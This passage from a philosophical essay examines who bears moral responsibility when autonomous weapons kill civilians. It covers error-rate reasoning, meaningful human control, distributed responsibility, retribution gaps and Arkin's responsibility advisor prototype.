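The commander can foresee that the mission may kill civilians, but not which engagement will kill them. Just before the seventeenth engagement, which kills the farm workers, nothing suggests that it will go wrong, and there is still a 99 percent chance that it will go well. But a commander who knows these figures cannot claim to be surprised that the mission killed civilians. Himmelreich writes more generally that neither people nor machines are perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, and that anyone can foresee mistakes. He adds that the standard of foresight probably rises with the stakes.

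The commander can also reduce the risk. Ending the mission early might cut the number of engagements to 10. Letting the weapon attack only tanks, and only in a part of the valley that civilians have left, might reduce the chance of error in each engagement to 0.2 percent.

| Mission | Engagements | Chance of a wrongful strike in each | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 40 | 1% | 33% |
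| Shorter duration | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| Smaller area and fewer target types | 40 | 0.2% | 8% |
| All of these limits | 10 | 0.2% | 2% |

Seumas Miller (2025) argues that control is a matter of degree and lists similar factors. He thinks that even a weapon that can learn may be acceptable if it cannot learn during a mission, carries a small payload, has a short range and good sensor data, and operates where there are no civilians. Some of these limits affect the severity of an error more than its probability. A smaller payload would leave the 33 percent unchanged, but fewer people would die in each wrongful strike.

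The example also shows that Himmelreich's two kinds of outcome are more alike than they first appear. Each limit rules out some of the launch's possible results. If the commander adds enough limits that the weapon can attack only one compound at one time, the mission becomes Himmelreich's first case, in which the commander controls the particular bombing. A commander who could easily have imposed these limits but did not is to blame for the risk being 33 percent rather than 2 percent.

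The assumption that strikes fail independently is doubtful, because copies of the same software have the same faults and one weapon may encounter the same confusing object repeatedly. Suppose instead that there is a 1 percent chance that a hidden fault makes all 40 strikes wrongful, and that otherwise all of them go well. The average number of wrongful strikes is the same as before, but the chance of any falls from 33 percent to 1 percent, and that 1 percent is now the chance of a massacre. A commander could not tell from a single accuracy figure which of these risks the mission carried.

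Often nobody knows the error rate. Suppose the weapon made no wrongful strikes in 100 realistic trials. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, that result rules out only error rates above about 3 percent. At 3 percent, a mission of 40 engagements has a 70 percent chance of at least one wrongful strike. Ruling out rates above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials without an error, and the commander would learn little from them if the valley looked different from the test range.

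Himmelreich assumes that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely the weapons are to malfunction, which may be optimistic. If they don't, it would be a mistake to assume instead that machines generally aim better than people. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) disputes the claim that autonomous weapons will be far more accurate than humans, and with it the idea that there will always be gaps in accountability for targeting mistakes.

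A weapon's unknown error rate does not excuse a commander who knew that it was unknown. According to Miller, politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon are responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. Responsibility is harder to assign when everybody had good evidence that the error rate was 1 percent but it was actually 10 percent. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* accepts that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. If the tests were thorough, the commander has a good excuse for the additional deaths, but not for ignoring the risk that the tests revealed.

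### Meaningful human control

Himmelreich's definition of control sets no standard for how well the weapon behaves. A weapon that dropped bombs at random over a city would satisfy it, as long as the weapon did nothing until ordered to. Diplomats and campaigners have wanted a stronger kind of control, which they call "meaningful human control". The phrase became popular before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

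Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on free will. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under the influence of a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone acting under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive a condition of their own from each of Fischer and Ravizza's two.

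The first is tracking, which requires the whole system, including its human operators, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. If children were present at a target, and their presence was a reason not to attack, the system would have to detect them and hold fire, and do so reliably across a range of situations. The paper gives the example of image recognition software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. Similarly, a weapon could seem to recognize military trucks but really be detecting the dirt roads in its training images. It would perform well until it mistook a school bus on a dirt road for a military truck.

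The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person among those who design or use it. That person must understand, or at least be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

Tracing does not require anyone to approve each strike, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that people can keep control from a distance. They disagree with some critics of autonomous weapons, who insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. However, they also reject the suggestion that NATO's existing targeting procedures would be enough, because commanders may follow a procedure without understanding the weapon. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a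 general would have to assess before using an autonomous weapon, including how it compares with weapons that people operate, whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether staff could shut it down immediately, whether the enemy could take over its software and how well its operators are trained.

Designers bear part of this burden. The paper compares the commander with an airline pilot, who has a duty to check before takeoff that the cockpit systems will let the pilot do what the job requires. The people who build those systems have a duty not to make the check too difficult.

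Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a situation where they think there would be a responsibility gap, because nobody meets both requirements of tracing. The programmers know a weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders know that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon, because they have too little training or experience with it.

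An army could realistically go wrong in this way, but somebody would probably still be to blame. Programmers who know that their customers overestimate a weapon ought to warn them, whether or not they feel responsible. Whoever gave the weapon to untrained commanders also made an obvious mistake. There would be a true responsibility gap only if all of these people had good excuses, for example if the programmers had given a clear warning and a competent training program had failed to get the warning across.

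The theory is also unclear about whose reasons the system must track, an ambiguity that Veluwenkamp (2022) sets out to resolve in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The original paper says that a system must respond to the moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, which suggests an objective standard. But it also discusses a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. The authors say that this weapon is under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad.

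That verdict makes sense if the purpose of the theory is to find someone to blame, but it is a poor guide to which weapons armies should use. The weapon that bombs a city at random raises the opposite problem. It responds to nobody's reasons and so is not under meaningful human control, yet the officer who launched it is plainly to blame. A lack of meaningful control is a strong reason not to launch a weapon, but a person who launches it anyway can still be responsible.

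### Many contributors

Himmelreich assumes, for simplicity, that officers at different levels control separate matters. In reality, many people influence whether a weapon is in a particular valley and how likely it is to go wrong. Schulzke (2013) makes this shared influence part of his answer to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He argues that the chain of command already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below. He concludes that if autonomous weapons operate within that system, people can attribute responsibility for the weapons' actions to their creators and to civilian and military superiors.

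In the invented example, a defense minister might have approved the weapon for use near farmland, a headquarters might have chosen the valley, and the commander on the spot might have decided how long the mission would last. Each one's responsibility for the farm workers' deaths would then be a separate question, since the minister, for example, may have ignored test results that the local commander never saw.

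Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) is less optimistic, arguing that dividing decisions in this way obscures command responsibility. This is the problem of many hands, as in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. It may also be unfair in principle to blame any of the dozens of people who contributed to a death, because each may have contributed so little.

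Miller replies that each participant in a joint action is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the outcome. He argues that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that they divide among themselves. If five people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, none of them is responsible for only a fifth of the murder. He also describes a drone strike on a man who is burying a bomb. A soldier reports the man, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They depend on one another and share the aim of killing the man if, and only if, they know that he is planting a bomb, so they are all jointly responsible for his death.

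The reply works well for the crew of a drone, but it is harder to apply to an engineer who worked on the image recognition software years earlier and knew nothing of the mission. Miller extends joint responsibility to designers and manufacturers who knew that a weapon's effects were unpredictable. But an engineer who did not know this and did not share the crew's aim seems to be only a cause of the death.

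Many small, excusable errors can also combine to cause deaths. Suppose someone labeled a few training images wrongly, the test team had no chance to try the weapon in fog, and headquarters extended the mission by a day for good military reasons. Any one of these might be harmless, but together they might lead the weapon to kill the farm workers. Three blameless acts do not become blameworthy when responsibility for them is shared.

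Miller's more promising suggestion is to change people's jobs. An institution can create a new duty, and a person who accepts the job can then be at fault for neglecting it. If an army made one officer responsible for checking that the tests covered the conditions of each mission, that officer could be at fault for missing the lack of tests in fog, which would otherwise be an unlucky combination of other people's decisions. The officer would need the time, information and authority to do the job, and without them would only be a scapegoat.

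Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can stop after launch, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would build one. But he accepts that an operator may have time to judge each strike in some battles and not in others. If a large formation of aircraft attacks, the crew may be able to decide only whether to start or stop the automatic defense. They are then responsible for that decision, without having to judge each target separately. Miller finds it more troubling when a single attacker is close to civilians and there is no time for any reliable judgment. He thinks using the weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of people. The commanders who jointly decided to use it would be responsible for the result, good or bad.

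### Commanding soldiers and commanding machines

Himmelreich compares the commander of an autonomous weapon to the commander of human troops, and cites a United States Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do. An opponent can reply that a soldier who murders a prisoner is the main culprit, with any blame for the commander added to the soldier's, and that replacing the soldier with a machine removes the main culprit.

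Schieman argues that a commander's blame does not depend on the soldier's. His example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and young sister. Green had needed a special waiver to join the army because of his criminal record. Before the murders he had told other soldiers, a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. In Schieman's view, Green's guilt does not excuse the leaders who kept him in his post despite overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to use force only against legitimate targets. By the same reasoning, a commander who sends out a weapon despite similar evidence about it is to blame, even though nobody can blame the weapon.

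This establishes the commander's share of the blame but not who would bear the soldier's. If the two shares are independent, replacing Green with a machine would remove his guilt and leave his leaders as guilty as before. Schieman answers that the weapon is a tool, so there is no soldier's share to assign. He adds that sophisticated weapons will demand more foresight and competence from their users. A decent soldier who finds that the enemy is surrendering will stop shooting, whatever the plan was, and officers rely on this. A commander cannot rely on a machine to have a conscience, and so has to plan for the enemy's surrender before the launch. Failing to do so is a fault that might not have mattered if the commander had sent soldiers.

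A commander who has taken this care does not deserve blame if the weapon still kills the wrong people, just as a soldier does not deserve blame for mistakenly firing on a tractor in poor light after taking every reasonable precaution. Replacing a soldier with a weapon removes a share of the blame only when a human in the weapon's place would have been guilty, as the pilot would be in Sparrow's case of the surrendering soldiers. Himmelreich treats even the possibility that a weapon will form the intention to kill illegitimate targets as one more risk that the commander decides to take. A weapon without intentions could still bomb soldiers who had surrendered, so before accepting one a commander can ask whether its designers gave it a firm rule against this and tested whether it can recognize a surrender.

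## Whether killing with no one to blame is wrong in itself

Sparrow's case against autonomous weapons rests on the premise that a war is just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Several philosophers reject this requirement, including some who accept that responsibility gaps occur.

### Respect and prosecution

Sparrow gives two main reasons for the requirement, and the first is respect for the people an army kills. He thinks the least an army owes its enemies is for someone to accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible, for the decision to take their lives. An army that fails to do this treats them "like vermin". The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The second reason is practical. If courts could not identify who was responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute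 anyone, and Sparrow expects this would have disastrous effects on how armies fight.

Sparrow also uses the respect argument to explain what is wrong with anti-personnel mines. The usual complaint is that mines do not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Sparrow adds that nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies. Whoever lays a minefield leaves it to chance whether a soldier or a farmer steps on a mine.

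But respect for the dead does not seem to require that someone be to blame for each death. Sparrow's requirement covers enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and most soldiers who die in a just war are lawful targets, so nobody is to blame for killing them. In their case, respect seems to require a person who made the decision and can defend it. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon can explain why he sent it, what limits he set and what he knew about its errors. He cannot say that he chose to kill a particular person, but neither can an officer who orders artillery fire on a trench. The comparison with mines is a stronger objection, though its force depends on how well the weapon tells tanks from tractors, since a weapon that does this better than a gunner leaves less to chance.

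The practical argument depends on what would happen if prosecutions became harder. Courts could still prosecute people who used an autonomous weapon recklessly or as a tool for a crime. But a commander who wanted to destroy a village might send a weapon he knew was unreliable and call the result a malfunction. He would deserve blame, so this would not be a responsibility gap, but a court might be unable to prove what he knew.

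### Blameless deaths and fair risks

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, argue that engineered things already cause some deaths for which nobody is to blame, and that this can be acceptable in war too. Their main example is a bridge. They use "tolerance level" to mean how reliable the bridge ought to be. For example, it might have to carry vehicles of up to 5 tons for 100 years, in temperatures from −20 to 50°C. To set the level, a regulator has to weigh the cost of a stronger bridge against how much harm a collapse would do and to whom.

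If a 7-ton truck brings the bridge down, the driver is to blame. If the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge collapses after rainfall expected only once in 300 years, it may be nobody's fault, because making it strong enough to survive would have used resources that could have done more good elsewhere.

With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller give the example of Mefloquine, a drug that prevents malaria but can cause hallucinations. Suppose the drug should cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. To check whether it meets this standard, regulators have to look at the rate across many patients. If the rate is acceptable, the company may owe compensation to a patient who hallucinates, but it may have done nothing wrong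 by selling the drug.

They apply the same reasoning to a weapon that attacks, for example, one non-combatant for every 100 combatants. If this rate were justified, the weapon would infringe the non-combatants' rights without violating them. The philosopher Judith Thomson drew this distinction. To infringe a right is to fail to give someone what they have a claim to, and an infringement is a violation only if one ought not to have committed it.

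Civilians in a war have a better complaint than people who use a bridge, because they did not agree to the risk and seem to gain nothing from it. The attacking army may also be protecting its own soldiers by moving danger onto civilians. Simpson and Müller illustrate this objection with two policies from the philosopher James Lenman. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, which leaves 20 expected deaths. The other nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, which leaves 11. The second policy saves more lives, but it puts a million people in greater danger for the sake of others.

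Simpson and Müller reply that the right comparison is with a war fought entirely by human soldiers. If autonomous weapons pose less risk to civilians than those soldiers would, the civilians benefit too, even though the attacking soldiers benefit more. They compare the civilians to villagers who live below a new dam. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

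They therefore require that the weapon put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, for example in air-to-air combat, and want governments to test and license such weapons.

The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the war would happen anyway. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that autonomous weapons might make governments too willing to fight. If a government would not have attacked without these weapons, they might put civilians in more danger overall, even if they are safer for civilians than soldiers are.

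Simpson and Müller also doubt that killing by machine is disrespectful in itself. They think that convention largely determines what counts as disrespect, and that people will get used to robots, as they got used to self-checkout terminals and artillery. That prediction may be right, but people can also get used to practices they should have kept objecting to. The comparison with artillery is more useful, because Sparrow must either condemn artillery as well or explain why killing unseen people from miles away is respectful enough when a gunner does it but not when a machine does.

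### The wish to punish

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, discusses everyday robots such as driverless cars, not weapons, and does not object to their use. He cites psychological research suggesting that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want a punishment that fits the culprit's guilt. He argues that as robots do more, they will cause more harm, and often neither they nor their makers will deserve a punishment that matches the harm. Danaher calls the result a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves the punishment.

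He thinks a gap in compensation is much easier to fill than a gap in punishment. An insurance fund can pay an injured person without finding anyone at fault, but it cannot supply someone who deserves punishment.

Danaher considers an objection from retributivists, who believe that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it. If nobody is guilty, then nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it, so a retributivist has nothing to complain about. Danaher grants this, but he worries about how people will behave when they cannot find a culprit. They may blame someone who is innocent, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. Companies might even design robots to attract blame that would otherwise fall on the company.

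These dangers could be greater in war. The relatives of the dead may live in the enemy's country and have little reason to believe an official finding that nobody was at fault. The army might also find it convenient to blame a junior operator.

*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) replies to Danaher by trying to undermine the intuitions behind the wish for retribution. However, his predictions could come true even if that wish is unjustified, since a public that wrongly demands a culprit can still ruin an innocent operator's life. Danaher's argument gives armies a good reason to protect their operators and explain their findings, but it does not show that a killing is worse because nobody was to blame for it.

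### Whether a gap does any harm

The philosopher Peter Königs accepts that responsibility gaps may occur, but challenges those who worry about them to say why they would be bad. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, reports that the worry Königs finds most compelling is that people will have no incentive to prevent harm if nobody is responsible for it. Königs answers that anyone who is negligent, reckless or malicious is still to blame, however autonomous the machine is. A gap can occur only when nobody has behaved badly, so there is no bad behavior for the threat of blame to discourage.

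Champagne replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a bachelor is by definition unmarried. Königs anticipates this reply and says that, on such a definition, he would deny that there are any responsibility gaps. The definition would not settle their disagreement about whether a wrongful death is any worse because nobody is to blame for it.

Champagne also objects, much as Sparrow would, that real autonomy in a robot would excuse its makers. He compares such a robot to a revolver loaded with cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction, from the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. He doubts it would be fair to hold a police officer responsible for where they went. But whoever issued such a gun to the police would be reckless, so the example supports Königs.

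A better reply to Königs is that avoiding blame is a low standard. A manufacturer that has done everything currently expected of it may have little reason to make the weapon safer, even if it could. Simpson and Müller note that making someone legally liable for every failure might do much to reduce unjust deaths. Such a rule could give the manufacturer an incentive to improve the weapon, but it would work whether or not the manufacturer deserved blame. Its benefit therefore does not show that the lack of a blameworthy person is itself bad.

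Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards responsibility as a dynamic process that can adapt to new technologies. *Responsibility gaps and technology* likewise attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility, not to advanced technology. The disagreement over whether a gap exists partly concerns which comes first, the facts about who is responsible or the practice of holding people responsible. If the practice comes first, people might extend it to cover autonomous weapons, as they have extended some of it to companies.

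Tigard is right that people have many ways of responding to harm and can develop new ones. But a practice can change for bad reasons. If an army responded to public anger by blaming operators for errors they could not have prevented, it would be treating them unjustly. Sparrow can therefore reply that this flexibility shows only that people will hold someone responsible, and that his question is whether they can do so fairly. Companies are not an encouraging precedent either. Danaher recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis many people were not satisfied with fines on banks and wanted individual bankers punished.

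### What victims may need

Much of what victims need does not depend on anyone being to blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the parents can demand that he explain what happened, assure them that he was being careful and acknowledge his part in it.

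Kiener argues that people who cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against are answerable for it, even if they did everything the duty required. He calls this "strict moral answerability". An accident involving an AI system may leave many people answerable, including the system's engineers, testers and users, so Kiener concludes that the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. But this answerability is close to accountability, so it can exist even when no one is to blame.

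*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) also argues that the responsibility gap is a set of problems, and that the difficulty of finding someone culpable is only one of them. A victim or a family may likewise want several different things.

| What they may want | Who could provide it | Does it require someone who deserves blame? |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The army, the commander or the manufacturer | No |
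| An apology that acknowledges the harm | Anyone who had a part in causing it | No |
| An apology that admits wrongdoing | The wrongdoer | Yes |
| Compensation | The state, the manufacturer or an insurer | No |
| Punishment | A court | Yes, if it is to be just |

An explanation may still leave a family dissatisfied. An army could tell them why it launched the weapon and that the software mistook a tractor for a truck, but not anyone's reason for killing their daughter, because nobody had one. The family of someone killed by a stray shell is in the same position.

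### An invented choice between 100 deaths and 60

Suppose an army can fight the same campaign in two ways. If it sends soldiers, they will wrongfully kill 100 people who are not legitimate targets, and someone will deserve blame for every death. If it sends autonomous weapons, they will wrongfully kill 60. Someone will deserve blame for 40 of those deaths, for example because a commander skipped a check, but nobody will for the other 20.

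Sparrow's position seems to count against the weapons, since nobody would be responsible for 20 of the deaths. But he objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and here someone is to blame for two thirds of the deaths. He could reply that only the other 20 deaths result from the weapons' own choices, and nobody is responsible for any of those.

Either way, the word "typically" leads to an implausible result. Suppose better training prevents all 40 of the blameworthy deaths. The weapons now kill only 20 people, but nobody is to blame for any of those deaths, so the weapons fail Sparrow's test more clearly than before. A weapon should not become less acceptable because people have stopped making culpable mistakes with it.

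His practical argument about war crimes points toward the weapons, unless the loss of prosecutions would lead to at least 40 further deaths.

Simpson and Müller would prefer the weapons if they reduced the risk to civilians fairly and nobody could feasibly make them safer. The total of 60 deaths does not show that the reduction is fair. Suppose that 10,000 civilians live in the area and that soldiers would expose each of them to a 1 percent risk. The weapons often mistake tractors for trucks, so 40 of the 60 civilians they kill are among the area's 1,000 farmers. The farmers' risk rises to 4 percent while everyone else's falls to about 0.2 percent. This is like Lenman's second policy, and the farmers could reasonably object to it.

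Danaher would predict that the families of the 20 will look for someone to punish and may choose the wrong person. The army should try to reduce that risk, but his argument does not settle which option is right. Königs's view favors the weapons. He would blame those at fault for the 40 deaths and see the other 20 as tragic, but would not count the lack of a culprit as a further harm. Champagne would insist that the 20 deaths present a problem of responsibility, though his argument does not show that this problem outweighs 40 lives. Tigard would deny that the 20 deaths are beyond the reach of responsibility, so he would have no reason of this kind to prefer the soldiers.

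A person who thinks blameless deaths are worse than blameworthy ones has to say how much worse. If a blameworthy death counts as 1 and a blameless death as *w*, the weapons' 40 blameworthy and 20 blameless deaths are as bad as the soldiers' 100 blameworthy deaths when 40 + 20*w* = 100, so *w* is 3. Each blameless death would have to be three times as bad as a death caused by someone's crime or negligence. That is hard to believe, especially since the victim dies in both cases and a blameworthy death also involves a person doing wrong. If the weapons would reduce the deaths from 100 to 60, and no group of civilians faced a higher risk as a result, the army should use them instead of the soldiers.

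The army would not know these figures in advance. It would probably investigate the deaths itself, and would then have an obvious interest in finding that nobody was at fault. If it recorded 35 of the 60 deaths as blameless when only 20 were, 15 families would be denied an admission of wrongdoing, and the people at fault would be free to make the same mistakes again.

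## Accepting responsibility before a mission

The responsibility advisor requires people to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon before it leaves on a mission. If nobody has done so, an army will find it easier to call a death nobody's fault. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) present the advisor as a reply to Sparrow in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*. They agree with him that someone must clearly be responsible for the use of these weapons, but they think this is possible if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage of deployment.

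They also think Sparrow overlooks weapons that already use force with some autonomy, such as cruise missiles and the Phalanx gun, which few people consider unethical. Anti-personnel mines are an exception, but in their view this is because mines cannot discriminate between targets. Their explanation does not include Sparrow's further complaint that nobody decides who will die.

### What the advisor is for

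Arkin and colleagues want the advisor to make clear who is responsible in two situations. In the first, an operator or commander overrides the software and the weapon causes a wrong as a result. In the second, the wrong is unintended and happens because the coded rules are deficient or because the operator or the software applied them badly. For example, a rule protecting hospitals might fail to cover a field hospital in tents. Arkin and colleagues say it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every such problem, since it is often hard to establish who is responsible even when humans commit war crimes.

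Their design has four levels of responsibility:

1. Someone authorizes the weapon for a particular mission.
2. Anyone who overrides the software accepts responsibility for doing so.
3. The authors of the rules of engagement accept responsibility for what they wrote, and the people who translate the rules into code accept responsibility for the translation.
4. The system verifies that only military personnel are in charge, because civilian operators have no legal authority to conduct lethal operations.

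The fourth level is more a check on who may accept responsibility than an acceptance of it. The third level matters most when the rules are deficient. The mistake was the author's if the rules of engagement never mentioned tents, and the translator's if the rules mentioned them but the code left them out. But the operator also accepted the rule before launch, and Arkin and colleagues do not explain how to divide responsibility between the operator and the other two.

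Arkin and colleagues explain why people should bear responsibility for a robot's actions by comparing the robot to a soldier who pleads that he was following orders. According to the account of the Nuremberg trials they use, this plea succeeded only if the soldier believed that the action was morally and legally permissible and the only morally reasonable one available. People can inspect a robot's beliefs, provided that it stores them explicitly and does not learn. Arkin and colleagues conclude that the people who designed, deployed and commanded the robot are responsible, because they controlled what it believed.

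The design restricts learning in response to Matthias, who accepted that people can check and correct software whose facts and rules are readable. It therefore excludes neural networks and similar methods from the ethical components. One component can revise the constraints based on experience, but only in readable form and never during a mission, and the advisor must explain the changes to the operator before the next launch.

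This answers Matthias as far as the rules are concerned. However, the rules are useful only if the weapon identifies targets correctly, and the project assumed that another part of the system would do this and estimate how certain each identification was. In a modern weapon that part would probably be a neural network, and an operator could read every rule without learning that the network misclassifies tractors as trucks.

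### Obligating and forbidding constraints

The software stores the rules as constraints. Forbidding constraints block lethal actions. Most of them come from the laws of war and stay in long-term memory from one mission to the next. Obligating constraints state what the weapon must attack on a particular mission. They come from the rules of engagement and stay in short-term memory. The weapon may fire only if at least one obligating constraint applies and no forbidding constraint does.

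The weapon may therefore be forbidden to attack a lawful target. On a mission to destroy radar stations, it could not attack an enemy supply truck unless an obligating constraint covered trucks. Arkin and colleagues think this strictness helps to assign responsibility, because an operator who has read the obligating constraints knows every purpose for which the weapon may use lethal force.

They contrast their design with a "kill box", an area in which an unmanned aircraft may release its weapons once it has identified a target and received authority to fire. Their design treats the area's boundaries as constraints. People must confirm the boundaries and the permitted classes of target before the mission, and the system must confirm each target again before engaging it.

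Each constraint is a record with several fields. The project's published example is a rule about cultural sites:

| Field | What it holds | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Whether the constraint obligates or forbids | Prohibition |
| Origin | Where the rule comes from | Laws of war |
| Activity | Whether the rule is in force on this mission | Active |
| Brief description | A short label in plain words | Cultural proximity prohibition |
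| Full description | The underlying rule in more detail | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science |
| Logical form | The condition that the software tests | The system has identified the target, and the target is near a cultural landmark |

A further field sorts constraints by principle, such as proportionality or military necessity, so that the software can process them in order.

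People read the descriptions, and the advisor uses them in its explanations, but the software tests the logical form. In the example, the two do not quite match. The full description forbids attacks on cultural property, while the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near such property. An operator who accepted the description might expect the weapon to attack a truck parked 200 meters from a mosque, but the weapon might not fire.

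That mistake would at least be a cautious one. But the software also needs a map that shows where the landmarks are. If the map leaves out a village shrine, the weapon will not protect it as described. An operator who has read only the description cannot find this error, so it would be unfair to blame him for it just because he clicked to accept the rule. The people who compiled the map or wrote the code could have found it.

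### From login to signature

The design requires the operator to look at every obligating constraint, understand its justification and acknowledge it. The explanations must show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the system identifies combatants and targets, and how it will choose a response in proportion to the threat. The operator learns the long-term constraints during training and must accept any later changes to them in writing.

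Arkin and colleagues built part of this design into MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning robot missions. The prototype takes the user through five steps:

1. The user enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training. A separate server checks these details, standing in for the Global Information Grid, the United States military's information network.
2. The user selects a mission from a library that a commander or other authorized person has supplied. The user can compare missions, read their summaries and histories, and rehearse them in simulation.
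3. The advisor displays the mission's obligations in plain text, one at a time. The user clicks a box to confirm familiarity with each one, and then sees case studies from the news that raise similar ethical issues. Each case study has a summary, a longer description, the applicable laws of war and a rating of its relevance.
4. The user reviews prohibitions in the same way, but only those that are new or have changed since the user's training.
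5. The user types his or her name to accept final responsibility. The advisor then passes the constraints to the ethical governor, and the mission can begin.

The design also calls for expert ethicists to judge similar earlier missions. The interface would display their opinions, and the operator would have to acknowledge reading them before launch. This would give the operator a second opinion on whether to use the weapon at all, which the prototype's news stories do only indirectly.

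The prototype also requires the final signature from the wrong person, or at least from too few people. Arkin and colleagues want the advisor to inform commanders as well as operators, but the five steps end with the name of the user at the console. The software assumes that the user's commander has already screened the missions in the library. Suppose a colonel adds a mission over a crowded market and a sergeant selects it from the list. The sergeant has to accept responsibility on several screens, but none of the five steps requires the colonel to do so.

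Someone who goes through the same screens before every mission may also stop reading them, a risk familiar from research on routine confirmations.

### The feasibility test

Arkin and colleagues tested whether the prototype would inform a user of all of a mission's obligations and prohibitions. An experimenter played a naive user trying to log on and carry out a mission. The test used two missions drawn from real events.

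The first, "Taliban Muster in Cemetery", re-created an event that the Associated Press reported on 14 September 2006, in which the military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the scenario, the system correctly identifies the fighters and determines that its weapons are appropriate. But the fighters have gathered at a religious or cultural site, and Arkin and colleagues interpret the laws of war as forbidding an attack there. The advisor presented the user with an obligation to fire on the targets and a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property.

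The second scenario came from a video titled "Apache Rules the Night". Insurgents are setting up an improvised bomb when an Apache helicopter fires on three of them, killing two and wounding the third. The pilot is told to kill the wounded man, and then destroys the remaining truck. Arkin and colleagues see several potential violations of the laws of war, including the killing of prisoners. They imagined an unmanned aircraft on a similar mission, in which the advisor gave its user the relevant rules, including the duties owed to prisoners of war.

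The researchers counted each scenario as a success because the right information appeared. This shows that the software could retrieve and display the correct rules for two missions. The only user was an experimenter pretending to be naive, so the test could not show whether a real operator would read the rules carefully, understand them or turn down a bad mission because of them.

The cemetery scenario provides little evidence about whether the advisor would improve decisions, because the military made the decision that Arkin and colleagues consider correct without using the advisor. An experienced operator might not even see the crucial warning, because the fourth step displays only new or changed prohibitions. Someone whose training had already covered cultural property would have to remember the rule. The ethical governor would still have to block the attack, but it would then be protecting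 the people in the cemetery without the advisor's help.

The helicopter scenario is harder for the advisor. The pilot was told during an attack to kill a wounded man, and may well have known the rule already. A reminder before takeoff might have made him more willing to refuse, but the test did not cover this.

Arkin and colleagues wrote that further experiments were under way on whether people who used the advisor followed the laws of war and the rules of engagement more closely than people who did not. The Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Lab's final report on the project, sent to the Army in September 2009, describes the advisor as "prototyped and demonstrated" but lists no publication with such a comparison. The project therefore ended with evidence that the advisor could display the rules, but no reported result on whether this changed what people did.

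### Volunteering for blame

Even if operators read every screen, accepting responsibility may not make a person responsible. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, argue that it can. They agree with Sparrow that it would be unfair to blame the programmers or the machine, or to assign responsibility to a commander. But they argue that a person of high rank, such as a general or a president, could freely agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapons do, which they call "blank check" responsibility.

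The person who signs the blank check need not be causally connected to a particular killing. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to the word "chair", which is linked to actual chairs only because people have agreed on it. They admit that scapegoating also assigns blame by decision, but they argue that the signer, unlike a scapegoat, gives informed consent. The signer knows the risk, receives the prestige of high office in return, and should also get the credit when the weapons perform well.

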